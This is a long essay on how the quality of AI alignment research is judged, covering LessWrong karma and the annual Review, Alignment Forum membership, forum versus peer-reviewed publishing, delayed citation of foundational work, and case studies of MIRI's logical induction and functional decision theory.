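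Karma cannot show that a result is correct or that it is new to people outside the community. Users can vote without checking a proof or even finishing the post. One critic of the forum suspected that many voters read little more than the title.

Karma also takes no account of how many people saw a post. LessWrong's front page ranks recent posts by karma and age, so early upvotes attract readers, who may add more upvotes. A commenter on the FAQ described a similar advantage for early comments, and proposed ranking comments by

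(upvotes + a) / (views + b),

where *views* is the number of times people have opened the page since the comment appeared, and *a* / *b* is the average number of upvotes per view. The constants stop a comment with one view and one vote from jumping to the top. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 100, an early comment with 40 upvotes from 2,000 views scores 0.02, while a late one with 10 upvotes from 200 views scores 0.04. Ranking by total upvotes would reverse the order.

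Karma scores from different years are hard to compare because users' votes count for more as they accumulate karma, so a recent post can outscore an older one that just as many people liked. Scores are also hard to compare across topics, as raw citation counts are, because a post about a popular subject has more potential voters.

### The LessWrong Review

Most of a post's readers see it within days of publication, before anyone has had much chance to build on it or find its mistakes. LessWrong therefore holds an annual Review, in which users reconsider posts from the previous calendar year. *Are we full of bullshit?*, the announcement of the Review for 2024 posts, argues that the site needs this check because experiments can settle few of the questions its users care about. Even when a machine learning experiment is easy to repeat, it may be unclear what the result shows about the danger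 from AI.

The Review begins with a preliminary vote. Users can give a post a vote of 1, 4 or 9 according to its importance. A vote of strength *n* uses *n*(*n* + 1)/2 points, so the three strengths use 1, 10 and 45 points. A user with 500 points can give the top rating to 11 posts, or the middle rating to 50. Posts with at least two positive votes move to a month of discussion, when anyone can write a review. Posts with at least one review then go to a final vote.

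| | Posts from 2023 | Posts from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts written | 6,264 | 4,826 |
| Nominated | 662 | 671 |
| At least one review and a positive vote total | 209 | 196 |
| Selected as the best of the year | 50 | 50 |
| People who wrote reviews | 100 | 94 |

These figures, from *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* and *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, cover posts on every subject. Only about 1% of posts reach the final 50, so a place there is good evidence of quality. Missing the final vote is much weaker evidence that a post is bad, because nobody nominated 86% of the 2024 posts, and a sound technical post could easily be among them.

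The Review's results depend partly on karma, because the organisers weight the final votes by each user's strong-vote power. They also depend on whose votes are counted. In the Review of 2020 posts, a post about a tool for estimating the risk of catching Covid-19 won easily among all voters, while Alignment Forum users put a draft report on when to expect advanced AI well ahead. An alignment researcher's ranking in the general results would partly reflect how many voters cared about the pandemic.

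One commenter on the 2024 announcement objected that the Review looks for the best posts and makes no real attempt to expose popular ones that turned out to be false. A defender replied that anyone can find those by comparing a post's original karma with its position in the Review. Another commenter pointed out that reviewing a post with no other reviews helps it qualify for the final vote, so a critic who thinks the post is bad may do better not to review it.

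LessWrong makes successful criticism visible by showing critical reviews with at least 10 karma whenever it highlights the post they criticise. For example, readers who skim the winners of the Review of 2023 posts see John Wentworth's opposing argument beside a leading entry about controlling untrusted models. But reviews may not change many votes. The organiser who announced the 2024 results said one review had influenced their own voting but few others had.

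### An attempt to review alignment posts in depth

Alignment researchers had been telling the LessWrong team for years that their field needed more review. In *Review AI Alignment posts*, a member of the team asked them to use the Review of 2021 posts as a trial. The organiser was reluctant to set up anything more official, because researchers did not yet share standards of quality.

Voters nominated 88 alignment posts, and the organiser asked for fairly detailed reviews of the ten that Alignment Forum voters had ranked highest. The leading posts included *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report on how to extract knowledge from a model, and *Finite Factored Sets*, which develops a mathematical framework for reasoning about time and causation. The organiser had already reviewed a series of discussions between MIRI researchers and their critics, and found that the review suggested new directions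 for work.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, doubted the trial would help. Shah thought many alignment posts were conceptually confused or asserted points without arguing for them, and that reviewers would have to reason better than the authors to fix this. Shah also expected reviewers to repeat familiar disagreements about whether a line of research was worth pursuing, when detailed comments on the work itself would be more useful. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research had similar doubts.

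A commenter replied that reviewers needn't be better than authors, so long as they make different mistakes. Shah accepted the point but still did not expect reviewers to catch many errors. Another participant suggested publishing the most popular posts with short notes from researchers who disagreed, so that newcomers could see which ideas were controversial. Shah answered that everyone already knew this, because outside small groups with a shared approach, alignment researchers disagree about the value of nearly every piece of work, even when they accept its technical claims.

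Such reviews mainly require experts' time. Shah already gave authors private comments, usually on papers, and estimated that public reviews would take perhaps ten times as much work. A public reviewer has to write for people with very different backgrounds instead of relying on everything the author knows. Reviewers have been paid for only a small part of this time. According to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, LessWrong's prizes for reviews of posts from 2022 included seven of $200, six of $100 and 18 of $50.

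Despite these doubts, Shah saw value in a good detailed review. It can show that a result is stronger or weaker than a casual reader would think, and a second person's explanation can make a difficult paper easier to understand. Timing may account for some of the disagreement. One of the Review's defenders suggested that detailed criticism is most useful soon after publication, while judgements about importance improve after a year or two. An annual vote on old posts is better suited to judging importance, but Shah mostly wanted help with detailed criticism.

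### The case against publishing only on forums

Even an excellent review on LessWrong does little for people who never visit the site. An academic who works on AI safety described urging alignment researchers outside universities to write for machine learning conferences. The researchers replied that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. The academic thought this overlooked that the researchers could not know which strangers had useful expertise, and that machine learning researchers were becoming more interested in safety.

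Outsiders who do find a post may not take it seriously. When one commenter showed LessWrong articles to people in machine learning, some had never heard of the author and assumed there was a reason for that. Others saw so little connection to code or mathematics that they could not even call the argument wrong. A machine learning researcher with an academic background disliked much about academic writing but still found LessWrong research harder to follow than academic papers, and had heard the same from colleagues.

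Writers who pay little attention to other fields may also repeat known work. One reader complained that posts on "semiotic physics" seemed to apply the study of complex dynamical systems to language models as though nobody had thought of it before. Such repetition is harder to spot when posts cite little earlier work. A critic in the discussion of the trial review said that a physics or computer science paper with no references would be unthinkable, but that forum posts proposing new theories often have none.

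A researcher who writes for both forums and journals thought that peer reviewers would quickly demolish some of what forum writers regard as progress, because it is incomplete or duplicates work the writers don't know about. The researcher had to think more clearly when writing for reviewers, and worried that people who never submit a paper never learn to do this. Nobody on a forum has to review a newcomer's work. Commenters often argue about one small point, which can leave the main claim unexamined.

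Critics also think that forum writers have poor incentives. The author does all the work of turning a post into a paper, while most of the benefit goes to people who can then find and use it, so authors will tend to publish too little. The academic suggested that funders require grantees to produce work that outsiders can read and assess, and also offered a more cynical explanation, that staying out of the literature protects researchers from competitors. Others found this implausible, since anyone can follow a link to a free post. They thought it more likely that formatting papers and answering reviewers is tedious, and that people exaggerate how much effort tedious work takes.

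Most of this evidence comes from personal experience, and people who join such discussions tend to have strong views. The evidence shows that some machine learning researchers dismiss forum posts, but not how many would have read the same ideas in a paper.

Several people on both sides recommended turning forum posts into arXiv preprints, which partly addresses the objection to publishing only on forums. Conversion can be quick if a post already looks like a paper, but some people reported that arXiv's moderators had rejected hasty conversions. One researcher helped turn forum material on Goodhart's law and on MIRI's research programme into preprints. Both needed extensive rewriting and expansion, but the researcher thought the work was clearly worthwhile.

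### The defence of forum publishing

The forum's supporters see it as more than a place to put work before it becomes a paper. Its founders, who preferred a forum to a journal from the start, invite researchers to post any thought they might raise with a colleague in the lab. Researchers can therefore share half-finished ideas, which a conference would reject and which might benefit most from criticism.

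A researcher who had recently moved from neuroscience to LessWrong thought that other sciences should copy the forum. Forum authors can get replies the same day, and everyone else can learn from them, while journal authors may wait months for comments from a few experts who discuss the manuscript in private. Other supporters doubted that peer review was worth the delay, since reviewers unfamiliar with alignment often focus on side issues. One critic of academic publishing complained of reviewers who demand citations of their own work, but still thought researchers should submit to academic venues.

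The most detailed defence of publishing only on forums came from a researcher who had worked on alignment full-time for two years without writing a peer-reviewed paper on the subject, and had no immediate plans to write one. This researcher, who studied what neuroscience implies for AI, divided the work into three parts: developing new ideas, explaining them to people concerned about catastrophic risk, and explaining them to machine learning researchers. All three matter, but time spent on one is not available for the others. The researcher estimated that, for some projects, preparing a conference paper would halve the time left for developing ideas and sharing them with the people best placed to use them. The loss could be much larger if the need for a publishable result affected the choice of project.

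The researcher compared this with climate science. Someone has to explain climate models to the public, but it would be a mistake to make every modeller write so that non-specialists can follow. Alignment researchers employed by computer science departments already write for machine learning conferences, and good ideas from the forum can reach a wider audience through them.

This researcher also tried to reach neuroscientists directly. The researcher wrote some posts in neuroscientists' terms, emailed questions to the scientists behind relevant papers, and asked scientists to comment on drafts that discussed their work. Sometimes a paper's author remarked that the researcher might be the first person to have read it closely, apart from the referees and the author's collaborators, so a published paper can have fewer careful readers than a blog post.

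The researcher's main opponent agreed that this worked but called it unusual. Most forum writers do not approach strangers in other fields so persistently. Early-career researchers without a doctorate also find it harder to get people to listen if they have no publications.

Whether a conference paper is worth writing depends on the work. If preparing papers halves a researcher's output, each result has to become at least twice as useful by reaching a wider audience to compensate. That is plausible for an experiment on chatbots, which thousands of machine learning researchers could use, but much less likely for an early attempt to define agency, which perhaps a few dozen people would read closely in any venue. This is an argument for choosing an outlet project by project, and against funders requiring every grant to produce a conference paper. It is also some reason to ask researchers who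 publish only on the forum how people outside it would find their work.

### Membership as a filter and a source of insularity

When the LessWrong team designed the Alignment Forum, nearly all the researchers they consulted said they would not take part in an open online forum because they expected low-quality comments. Restricted membership gave them a place where most of what they read would be worth their time. One person involved in the design added that opening a forum later is much easier than closing one after its quality has declined.

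The applicant who complained in 2021 was a doctoral student working on interpretability who had applied twice in 2020 and again the following spring, and received no reply. Meanwhile, the student wrote a survey of the interpretability literature with Owen Shen, who was a member. Shen posted it on the forum, but a software fault prevented the student from answering comments on it. The student had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than to join the forum.

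The administrator apologised and explained that the team uses applications as background information for its occasional rounds of invitations. The applicant still did not meet the standard for membership without more relevant papers or excellent references. The administrator conceded that the team might have a blind spot about interpretability. Interpretability researchers could publish in ordinary computer science venues, so the moderators had missed much of their work. By the end of 2025, interpretability was the largest category of safety research at the main conferences, with about a third of the papers in Silva and Oduro's count.

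The Alignment Forum's moderators cared about quality but knew some subjects much better than others, and their way of choosing members can reinforce this imbalance. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, one suggested test is whether a moderator would reliably promote a candidate's comments. Candidates who share the moderators' interests and way of arguing are more likely to pass. Luck and timing also played a part. According to the same discussion, a moderator approved three or four people while going through old applications before an event for MIRI's summer fellows.

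Whether the Alignment Forum seems closed depends on what it is compared with. The administrator likened membership to a seat on a conference's committee, and said that anyone can comment through LessWrong, which is easier than replying to a journal article. Shah thought the forum resembled researchers' private conversations at conferences and had made more of them public, but expected academics to compare it with conference proceedings, to which anyone can submit. Until August 2021, newcomers to the forum could find only a form that nobody answered, and had to know already that the way in was through LessWrong, a site about rationality.

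Supporters of the filter asked why the forum didn't offer trial memberships or explain its rejections. In reply, the administrator estimated that writing reasons for every decision would occupy two or three people full-time. The team also expected people whose trials ended without an invitation to be angrier than people who had never had a trial. These reasons are understandable, but an outside funder still can't tell whether someone's absence from the forum reflects weak work, an unfamiliar subject or a lack of contacts.

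### What a post, a high score and a critical exchange show

A LessWrong post by itself shows only that someone has written down an idea and posted it under a name or pseudonym. If the post is also on the Alignment Forum, either its author has earned the administrators' trust or at least one member or administrator thought other researchers should see it. That is some evidence of relevance and competence, but it doesn't mean anyone has checked the argument line by line.

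A high karma score on the Alignment Forum is most useful for deciding what to read. Of two posts from the same month on the same topic, the one with more karma probably interested more of the field's established researchers. A low score is weaker evidence, especially for mathematics that few voters can follow. Voters reward work they want to see more of, so karma is closer to a measure of uptake than of correctness.

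A detailed exchange between a critic and an author can provide evidence about whether a post is correct, because an outsider can see what the critic attacked and how the author responded. Suppose a post presents an experiment as evidence that a training method makes a model more honest. Fifty comments praising it would add little evidence. But a researcher who favours another method might point out that the model could have learned to say what its graders wanted to hear, and the author might then run a test that distinguishes between the two explanations. A reader who could not have found the flaw can still understand why it mattered and whether the new test deals with it. Shah compared the reader of a good review to a judge who hears both sides of a debate.

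A discussion in a post's comments is evidence only about the points it covers. That evidence is stronger if the critic knows the subject and had some reason to want the claim to fail, and weaker if the participants are colleagues who share the same assumptions. A lack of criticism is hard to interpret because nobody has to comment on a post, whereas a conference usually assigns at least three reviewers to each paper. By 2021, the Alignment Forum had about 9,000 comments on 2,000 posts, or 4.5 per post, including authors' replies and passing remarks. A post without criticism may be sound, or the people who could have criticised it may have found it uninteresting or confusing.

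A funder assessing an organisation that publishes much of its work on the forum, as Redwood Research and Conjecture have done, could read the longest critical exchange under each of its main posts. This would take an afternoon, and the funder would learn more about the quality of the research than from the organisation's total karma. Where no such exchange exists, the funder would have to find a critic, a service that proposals such as *An alignment journal coming soon* are meant to provide.

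## Why foundational work scores low

A theorist who spends three years trying to define agency may end up with one long preprint, no conference papers and a handful of citations, whether or not the work led to an important discovery. Several features of foundational work would keep its scores low even if the research were excellent, and they affect different indicators.

### Reviewers and benchmarks

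A conference needs at least three reviewers who can follow a paper and have no recent ties to its authors. The 2025 survey of AI safety organisations found only eight full-time staff at the organisations working on agent foundations. If three of them write a paper together, conflict-of-interest rules may exclude most of the other five. The paper then goes to reviewers from neighbouring subjects such as learning theory, who have a few weeks to check the proofs and work out why the problem matters.

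This shortage makes conference acceptance decisions noisier, which hurts strong papers but helps weak ones. Reviewers who cannot see the point of a paper may also mark it down for significance, whether it is strong or weak.

Theorists also suspect that machine learning conferences reward benchmark results. Most accepted safety papers do report automated metrics, but Silva and Oduro's count could not show whether reviewers prefer them. *2018 Update Our New Research Directions* (2018), written largely by Nate Soares, then head of MIRI, describes MIRI's aim as "deconfusion", which means making it possible to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. Soares knew of no AI venue for a paper whose message is that its authors used to be confused about something and are now a little less so. The clarified idea often sounds obvious once stated, so reviewers see little to admire in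 it. Soares also admitted that, in papers written for academic venues, he had explained the original confusion poorly.

These two causes can explain why there are few papers at NeurIPS or ICML. They explain less convincingly why there are none at theory conferences, where reviewers routinely check proofs and do not expect benchmark scores.

### Few people who could cite the work

A community this small also produces few citations. If all eight people in the survey wrote two papers a year and cited the same theorem in every one, the theorem would gain only 16 citations a year from them. *2018 AI Safety Literature Review* (2018), written for donors, describes MIRI's mathematics as unlikely to be produced by academics. That is a reason to fund the work, since nobody else is likely to do it, but academics will probably also cite it rarely, because people who do not work on a problem seldom need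 its results.

Theorists could try to reach the much larger audience in machine learning, but new ideas have more trouble getting attention in large fields. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. When electrical engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of the field's citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 16.7%, while the share of the least-cited half fell from 43.7% to slightly above 20%. Chu and Evans think overloaded readers and reviewers make sense of new papers by relating them to famous ones, so a paper that doesn't resemble a famous one is less likely to be published, read or cited.

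Field size also affects how quickly a successful paper becomes highly cited. Chu and Evans looked at papers from 1980 that eventually joined the most-cited 0.1% in their subject. They estimate that the median paper in this group took nine years to reach the top 0.1% in a subject with 1,000 papers a year, and less than a year in a subject with 100,000.

Machine learning is a large field by this standard, so a theory paper aimed at its readers will probably catch on immediately or never, while one aimed at a small specialism may gain citations gradually. This is a rough extrapolation, because Chu and Evans studied broad subjects and nobody knows whether the same patterns hold in a community of a few dozen people. They also could not prove that field size causes the patterns, because fields mature as they grow, but size still mattered after they controlled for the passage of time.

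### Late recognition

Slow recognition lowers the citation counts and h-index that a funder sees. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, followed 1,056,936 articles published in 2001 for 14 years. They called an article novel if its reference list paired journals that no earlier article had cited together, and they gave more weight to pairs whose journals had little in common. Only 11% of articles made a new pair. They classed articles in the top 1% of their field for novelty as highly novel.

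Highly novel articles were less likely than similar articles without new pairs to be among the most-cited 1% of their field in the first three years, but more likely from the fourth year on. Over the full 14 years, their odds were 40% higher. Moderately novel articles had a clear advantage only after nine years or more.

Even with a 40% increase in the odds, a highly novel article is unlikely to reach the top 1%. If an ordinary article has a 1% chance, a highly novel one has a chance of about 1.4%. Funders who judge by three-year counts will miss some future successes, but those who simply back novelty will mostly fund papers that never reach the top 1%.

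This applies to some AI safety papers more than others. The measure relies on references to journals, whereas safety researchers mostly cite conference papers, preprints and forum posts. Foundational work also isn't necessarily novel by this measure, since a new paper on a decision problem may cite the same journals as earlier ones. But a paper that uses ideas from financial markets to solve a problem in logic would probably count as novel, and a three-year grant would end just before such papers tend to overtake others in citations.

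Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, studied much longer delays. A "sleeping beauty" is a paper that attracts little attention for years and then suddenly becomes popular. Earlier researchers had concluded that such papers were very rare, but their results depended on arbitrary rules about how long a paper had to sleep. Ke and colleagues avoided this by calculating a "beauty coefficient" for 22 million papers. They drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its year of publication to its citations in its peak year, *m*, and measured how far the real counts fell below the line:

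B = the sum, from *t* = 0 to *m*, of (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ),

where cₜ is the number of citations in year *t* and ℓₜ is the height of the line in that year. A paper that peaks immediately has a coefficient of 0. A long quiet period followed by a high peak produces a large one.

Ke and colleagues found a continuous range of delays, with no gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. Many of the extreme cases came from mathematics, physics and chemistry. One is the 1927 paper that introduced the Wilson interval, which Navaie used in the pilot study of alignment papers. The 1927 paper's citations began rising sharply around 1999.

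A hypothetical example shows what late recognition can do to a grant. An experiment on chatbots and a theorem about agents each receive 120 citations over fifteen years:

| Years since publication | Experiment | Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 40 | 2 |
| 3–5 | 43 | 3 |
| 6–8 | 22 | 5 |
| 9–11 | 10 | 28 |
| 12–14 | 5 | 82 |
| Total | 120 | 120 |

When both grants come up for renewal after three years, the experiment has 40 citations and the theorem has 2. After nine years the totals are 105 and 10. They become equal only at the end of the fifteenth year, when the theorem is gaining far more citations each year than the experiment. If the theorist lost the grant at the first renewal and left the field, there might be nobody to develop the theorem or explain it to the people who could use it.

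The funder's mistake is also unusual. If the theorem's yearly citation counts are 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 8, 16, 24, 28 and 30, its beauty coefficient is about 59. In Ke and colleagues' data, a coefficient of about 33 was enough to put a paper in the top 1%. The coefficient also depends on how many citations a paper gets in its peak year, so it can't show how many minor papers were recognized late.

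### Results that fit no discipline

Foundational papers often draw on several disciplines without fitting neatly into any of them. Wang and colleagues found that highly novel articles were more likely to become top-cited in other fields, but not necessarily in their own. These articles also appeared in journals whose impact factor (the average number of citations to a journal's recent articles) was 18% lower than that of the journals publishing comparable articles. Ke and colleagues also found that recognition often came from other fields when they studied the thousand most extreme "sleeping beauties", papers that receive little attention for years and are then heavily cited. For about 80% of them, at least three-quarters of the citations came from other disciplines.

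Interdisciplinary work tends to score low on journal prestige and on early citations from close colleagues. Its field-normalised score also depends on which field an evaluator picks. A paper on decision theory for artificial agents has to satisfy philosophers, who ask how it relates to decades of argument about rational choice, and machine learning reviewers, who ask what it helps them build. Both questions are reasonable, but a nine-page paper has little room to answer both.

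Readers in other fields can start citing a neglected paper years later only if they find it. The papers in these studies that gained citations late were mostly in journals that libraries and databases had covered for decades. An economist searching in 2040 is much less likely to find a foundational result in a forum post.

### MIRI's decision not to publish

In 2018, MIRI chose to keep most of its new research private. Under its "nondisclosed-by-default" policy, results would stay internal unless staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. Such a policy lowers every indicator, since an unpublished result doesn't count towards an organisation's paper total and cannot receive acceptances, citations or karma.

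MIRI worried that insights into alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. It compared two earlier discoveries, interval arithmetic and probability theory. Interval arithmetic tracks rounding errors in a calculation without making it faster, so an alignment result like that would be safe to share. But probability theory turned out to be central to the development of machine learning. MIRI thought it very hard to know in advance which of the two a new idea would resemble.

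The policy was also meant to help researchers think. Some had noticed themselves avoiding ideas that might prove dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Soares added that explaining half-formed ideas took a lot of time and did outsiders little good. Physicists did not need to read Michael Faraday's hundreds of pages on his electrical experiments, because James Clerk Maxwell later condensed the ideas into a few equations. MIRI hoped to share its own ideas once they were similarly condensed.

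MIRI expected substantial drawbacks: it would get less feedback, recruiting would be harder, and donors would struggle more to tell whether the work deserved support. Supporters could reasonably say that a lack of papers after 2018 was no evidence of poor research, but they had no new papers to show that the research was good. They had to trust the staff, who in 2018 did not expect the new research directions to die out soon. In December 2020, MIRI announced that those directions had largely failed.

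The policy does not explain how MIRI's earlier work scored, because MIRI had published that work openly. Reviewers responded very differently to two of its best-known results.

### "Logical Induction"

Ordinary probability theory does not allow for uncertainty about mathematics. It requires a reasoner to be at least as sure of a statement's logical consequences as of the statement itself, so anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 should already be certain of the 87,653rd digit of π. In practice, people and computers have limited time and have to guess at facts they have not yet worked out.

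*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a standard for guessing well whether mathematical statements are true. In its hypothetical market, a share in each statement pays $1 if the statement is true. Each day the reasoner sets a price for every share and must buy or sell at that price. A price of 10 cents for "this digit is a 7" represents a belief of 10%. A theorem prover gradually settles more statements. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no trading strategy that a computer can run efficiently could make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited loss.

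If the prices kept missing a pattern that an efficient program could detect, a trader could profit from it forever, so a logical inductor must eventually learn every such pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet this standard, though they intended it as an ideal of good reasoning, not a practical tool.

*Logical Induction* appeared as a preprint on 12 September 2016 and reached its fifth version in December 2020. MIRI reported in August 2017 that its researchers had presented the work at the 16th Conference on Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge, which brings together computer scientists, economists, logicians and philosophers. In the conference version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) connected the result to a long literature by listing twelve properties that they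 and earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner with limited time. They had designed logical inductors to have two of these properties, and showed that the other ten followed.

The peer-reviewed conference version leaves out the proofs to save space and refers readers to the preprint, so the conference's acceptance does not show that any reviewer checked the proofs. Because the two versions have different titles, a database may also split their citations between separate records.

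Logical induction attracted attention outside MIRI soon after it appeared. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016), a post on a mathematics blog, introduced it to mathematicians, though a critic remarked that the people blogging about it were already close to MIRI. A prominent machine learning researcher also reviewed the work very favourably for Open Philanthropy, according to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project*, although the funder's advisers remained sceptical of MIRI's research on balance. Soares admitted in 2018 that most machine learning researchers had no use for logical induction. He thought it was valuable because it showed that a sensible theory of mathematical guesswork was possible at all.

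### Functional decision theory

In one thought experiment, the police arrest a woman and her clone and question them separately. If both stay silent, each goes to prison for one year. If both confess, each gets five years. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. According to causal decision theory, the most popular account of rational choice, the woman should compare what each act would cause. Her confession cannot affect her clone's choice, and it shortens her sentence whatever the clone does, so she should confess. The clone reasons the same way, and both serve five years.

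*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes that the woman instead ask what would happen if silence were the correct answer to this type of problem. Because her clone reasons exactly as she does, both would then stay silent and serve only one year.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who works on decision theory, refereed the paper for a philosophy journal and later described the review in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He had advised the journal to accept a resubmission with major revisions, but the paper had already gone through one round of revision, and the editors rejected it.

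Schwarz thinks functional decision theory is wrong. Suppose someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. Under this theory, the victim should refuse, because blackmailers tend to leave alone people who would refuse. Schwarz calls this advice insane, since the victim is already being blackmailed. One reader objected that a blackmailer who predicted perfectly would never have targeted such a person, and Schwarz answered that the blackmailer in the example sometimes predicts wrongly. But Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises, and says this disagreement was no reason to reject the paper.

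Schwarz said a philosophy paper should make a significant point, explain it clearly, place it correctly in the existing literature and support it with coherent arguments. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares's paper met only the first standard. They seemed to switch between two definitions, sometimes asking what would happen if the agent acted differently and sometimes what would happen if the theory gave different advice. They did not mention closely related proposals by David Gauthier and Justin Fisher. Their claim that followers of the theory do better than other people depended on how one measures success.

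The most technical objection is that the theory requires people to imagine mathematical impossibilities. Its advice in a given case is a mathematical fact, so supposing it had advised something else is like supposing that 7 is not prime. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false statement, including contradictory predictions about what would happen next. Yudkowsky and Soares needed a way to specify which consequences to consider, and they acknowledged that finding one was the main open problem.

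*A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's "On Functional Decision Theory"*, a reply on LessWrong, calls several of Schwarz's criticisms unfair or plainly wrong. But Schwarz knew the subject, gave detailed reasons and thought that a few more rounds of major revisions would probably have made the paper publishable, so a shortage of qualified reviewers or a preference for benchmarks cannot explain the rejection. Highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions, so a single rejection would be weak evidence without the reasons. MIRI's priorities may also have contributed, since by 2018 it was encouraging researchers to treat clear exposition as secondary.

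The theory did reach a leading journal in 2020, when the *Journal of Philosophy* published "Cheating Death in Damascus", in which Soares and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein defend it. The title refers to a puzzle about a man who knows that Death has predicted where he will be tomorrow and will be waiting there. If he decides to flee from Damascus to Aleppo, he has reason to think Death will be in Aleppo, and if he decides to stay, he has reason to think Death will be in Damascus. Under causal decision theory he keeps changing his mind, and Levinstein and Soares argue that their theory gives him a stable answer.

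Acceptance there shows that philosophers considered the argument worth discussing, though not that they agreed with it. It also makes it hard to argue that philosophy journals won't consider the theory. Someone who counted journal articles in 2019 would have given the theory no credit, but a year later it had an article in one of the most selective journals in its discipline.

Philosophers have been slower to take up the theory. MacAskill wrote in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that many people in the rationality community took it very seriously, but that academic decision theorists did not and had said little about it publicly. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes the two sides as stuck, each relying on its own intuitions. Philosophers often cite theories to attack them, so even a theory that specialists had studied and rejected could have many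 citations. Their silence about this one may therefore mean that they had not studied it closely.

### The case that the scores are right

Foundational work may score low because it has made little progress or because other researchers have little use for it. Little-cited papers usually stay little cited, which supports this explanation. The database that Ke and colleagues used held about 35 million papers, and more than a third had no citations, though some were too recent to have gained any. Of the cited papers, nearly 90% had already passed their citation peak and declined sharply. Van Raan (2015) reports in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* that the chance of a sudden rise in citations falls rapidly the longer a paper goes almost unnoticed. *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016) calls delayed recognition "a more or less rare phenomenon".

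Agent foundations may also attract few people because researchers doubt its value. The main conferences accepted hardly more papers on it in 2025 than in 2020, despite the boom in safety research. Researchers who chose other topics may have done so for the money, or because they decided that the mathematics of idealised agents had little to offer people working with language models.

MIRI's own account gives this explanation some support. Soares expected most outsiders to see its new research as only of academic interest, and conceded that the case for its importance rested mostly on abstract arguments. In a 2016 online discussion, a critic argued that if well-informed experts study a group's work at length and remain unimpressed, the work is more likely to be weak than misunderstood. Soares replied that MIRI's choice of problems drew on more than a decade of thought, and that outsiders did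 not yet have a textbook from which to learn the background. Both may be right, but if only insiders can see the value of the research, a donor cannot distinguish it from research with no value.

Recognition may also come too late for the work to help. If machine learning researchers first notice a theorem in 2040, it cannot influence systems that companies build in 2028. A funder who expects dangerous AI within a few years could therefore count slow uptake as a defect, unless the few people who design those systems understand the result much earlier than everyone else.

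A low score should still count for less against foundational work than against applied work. Suppose a funder believes that one project in five is valuable. Among foundational projects, 80% of the valuable ones and 95% of the others have few citations after three years. Few citations should then lower the funder's estimate that a foundational project is valuable only from 20% to about 17%, while a high count should raise it to 50%. If just 30% of valuable applied projects have few citations, and 95% of the others do, few citations should lower the estimate for an applied project to about 7%. These percentages are invented, but they show that citation counts can be informative even when they are biased against foundational work. In this example, few citations still count slightly against a foundational project, not in its favour.

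### Telling bias from a fair verdict

The most useful evidence would come from specialists who have no stake in AI safety. Philosophers and logicians were studying uncertainty in mathematics long before MIRI existed. If they prove new theorems about logical inductors or teach the idea to their students, neglect by machine learning researchers will look like a poor guide to the work's quality. If they read the paper and keep using older methods, the low scores will look fairer. Decision theorists could provide similar evidence about functional decision theory, and learning theorists about mathematical models of how agents learn. Interest from any of these specialists would be stronger evidence if they had never worked for MIRI or received its money.

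This test is better at detecting insight than relevance to risk. Logicians might admire a theorem that makes no difference to safety and be bored by a definition that helps a company avoid a disaster. The test also works only if specialists have read the research, which is doubtful for much of the work posted on forums.

If reviewers of foundational papers mostly ask for experiments or admit that they could not follow the mathematics, low acceptance rates reflect the conference more than the work. But if they point out gaps in proofs or overlooked earlier results, those criticisms count against the papers. ICLR publishes its reviews of rejected papers, so anyone could check which kind of criticism is more common among the theory papers submitted there.

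An evaluator can also check whether researchers are answering their own questions. Yudkowsky and Soares said in a 2017 paper that they needed an account of what would follow if a mathematical fact were different. The paper's citation count does not affect whether anyone has since supplied one that satisfies logicians. In 2018, Soares reported having solved the original version of another open problem, from MIRI's 2014 research agenda, about agents that build or become more capable successors. Outsiders could not check the solution at the time because the paper describing it was still forthcoming, with no firm date.

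## The indicators applied to MIRI, Redwood Research and Conjecture

Between 2016 and 2023, a major funder and several critics publicly assessed MIRI's mathematics, Redwood Research's experiments and Conjecture's forum posts. Enough time has passed to compare their verdicts with what happened next.

### Five results from MIRI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was deciding how much to give MIRI. It considered $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It found few people who clearly had the background to judge MIRI's work, which often fell outside any academic subfield, so it set up an unusually thorough review.

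MIRI sent five results from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, because the funder wanted to know what one more researcher would probably contribute. The funder also wanted to avoid older work that MIRI might have done with Paul Christiano, one of the funder's advisers. Four results dealt with uncertainty about mathematics, the subject of "Logical Induction". The fifth dealt with how a computer system can reason reliably about systems like itself.

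The other technical advisers were Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of the four advisers reviewed each written result. Open Philanthropy also commissioned outside reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student, although the assignments it lists add up to only seven reviews.

| Result | Status in 2016 | Outside reviews | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | Conference paper | 1 | Technically impressive |
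| "Optimal Predictors" | Unpublished draft | 2 | Very mixed |
| "Inductive Coherence" | Preprint | 2 | Unimpressive |
| "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" | Preprint | 2 | Unimpressive |
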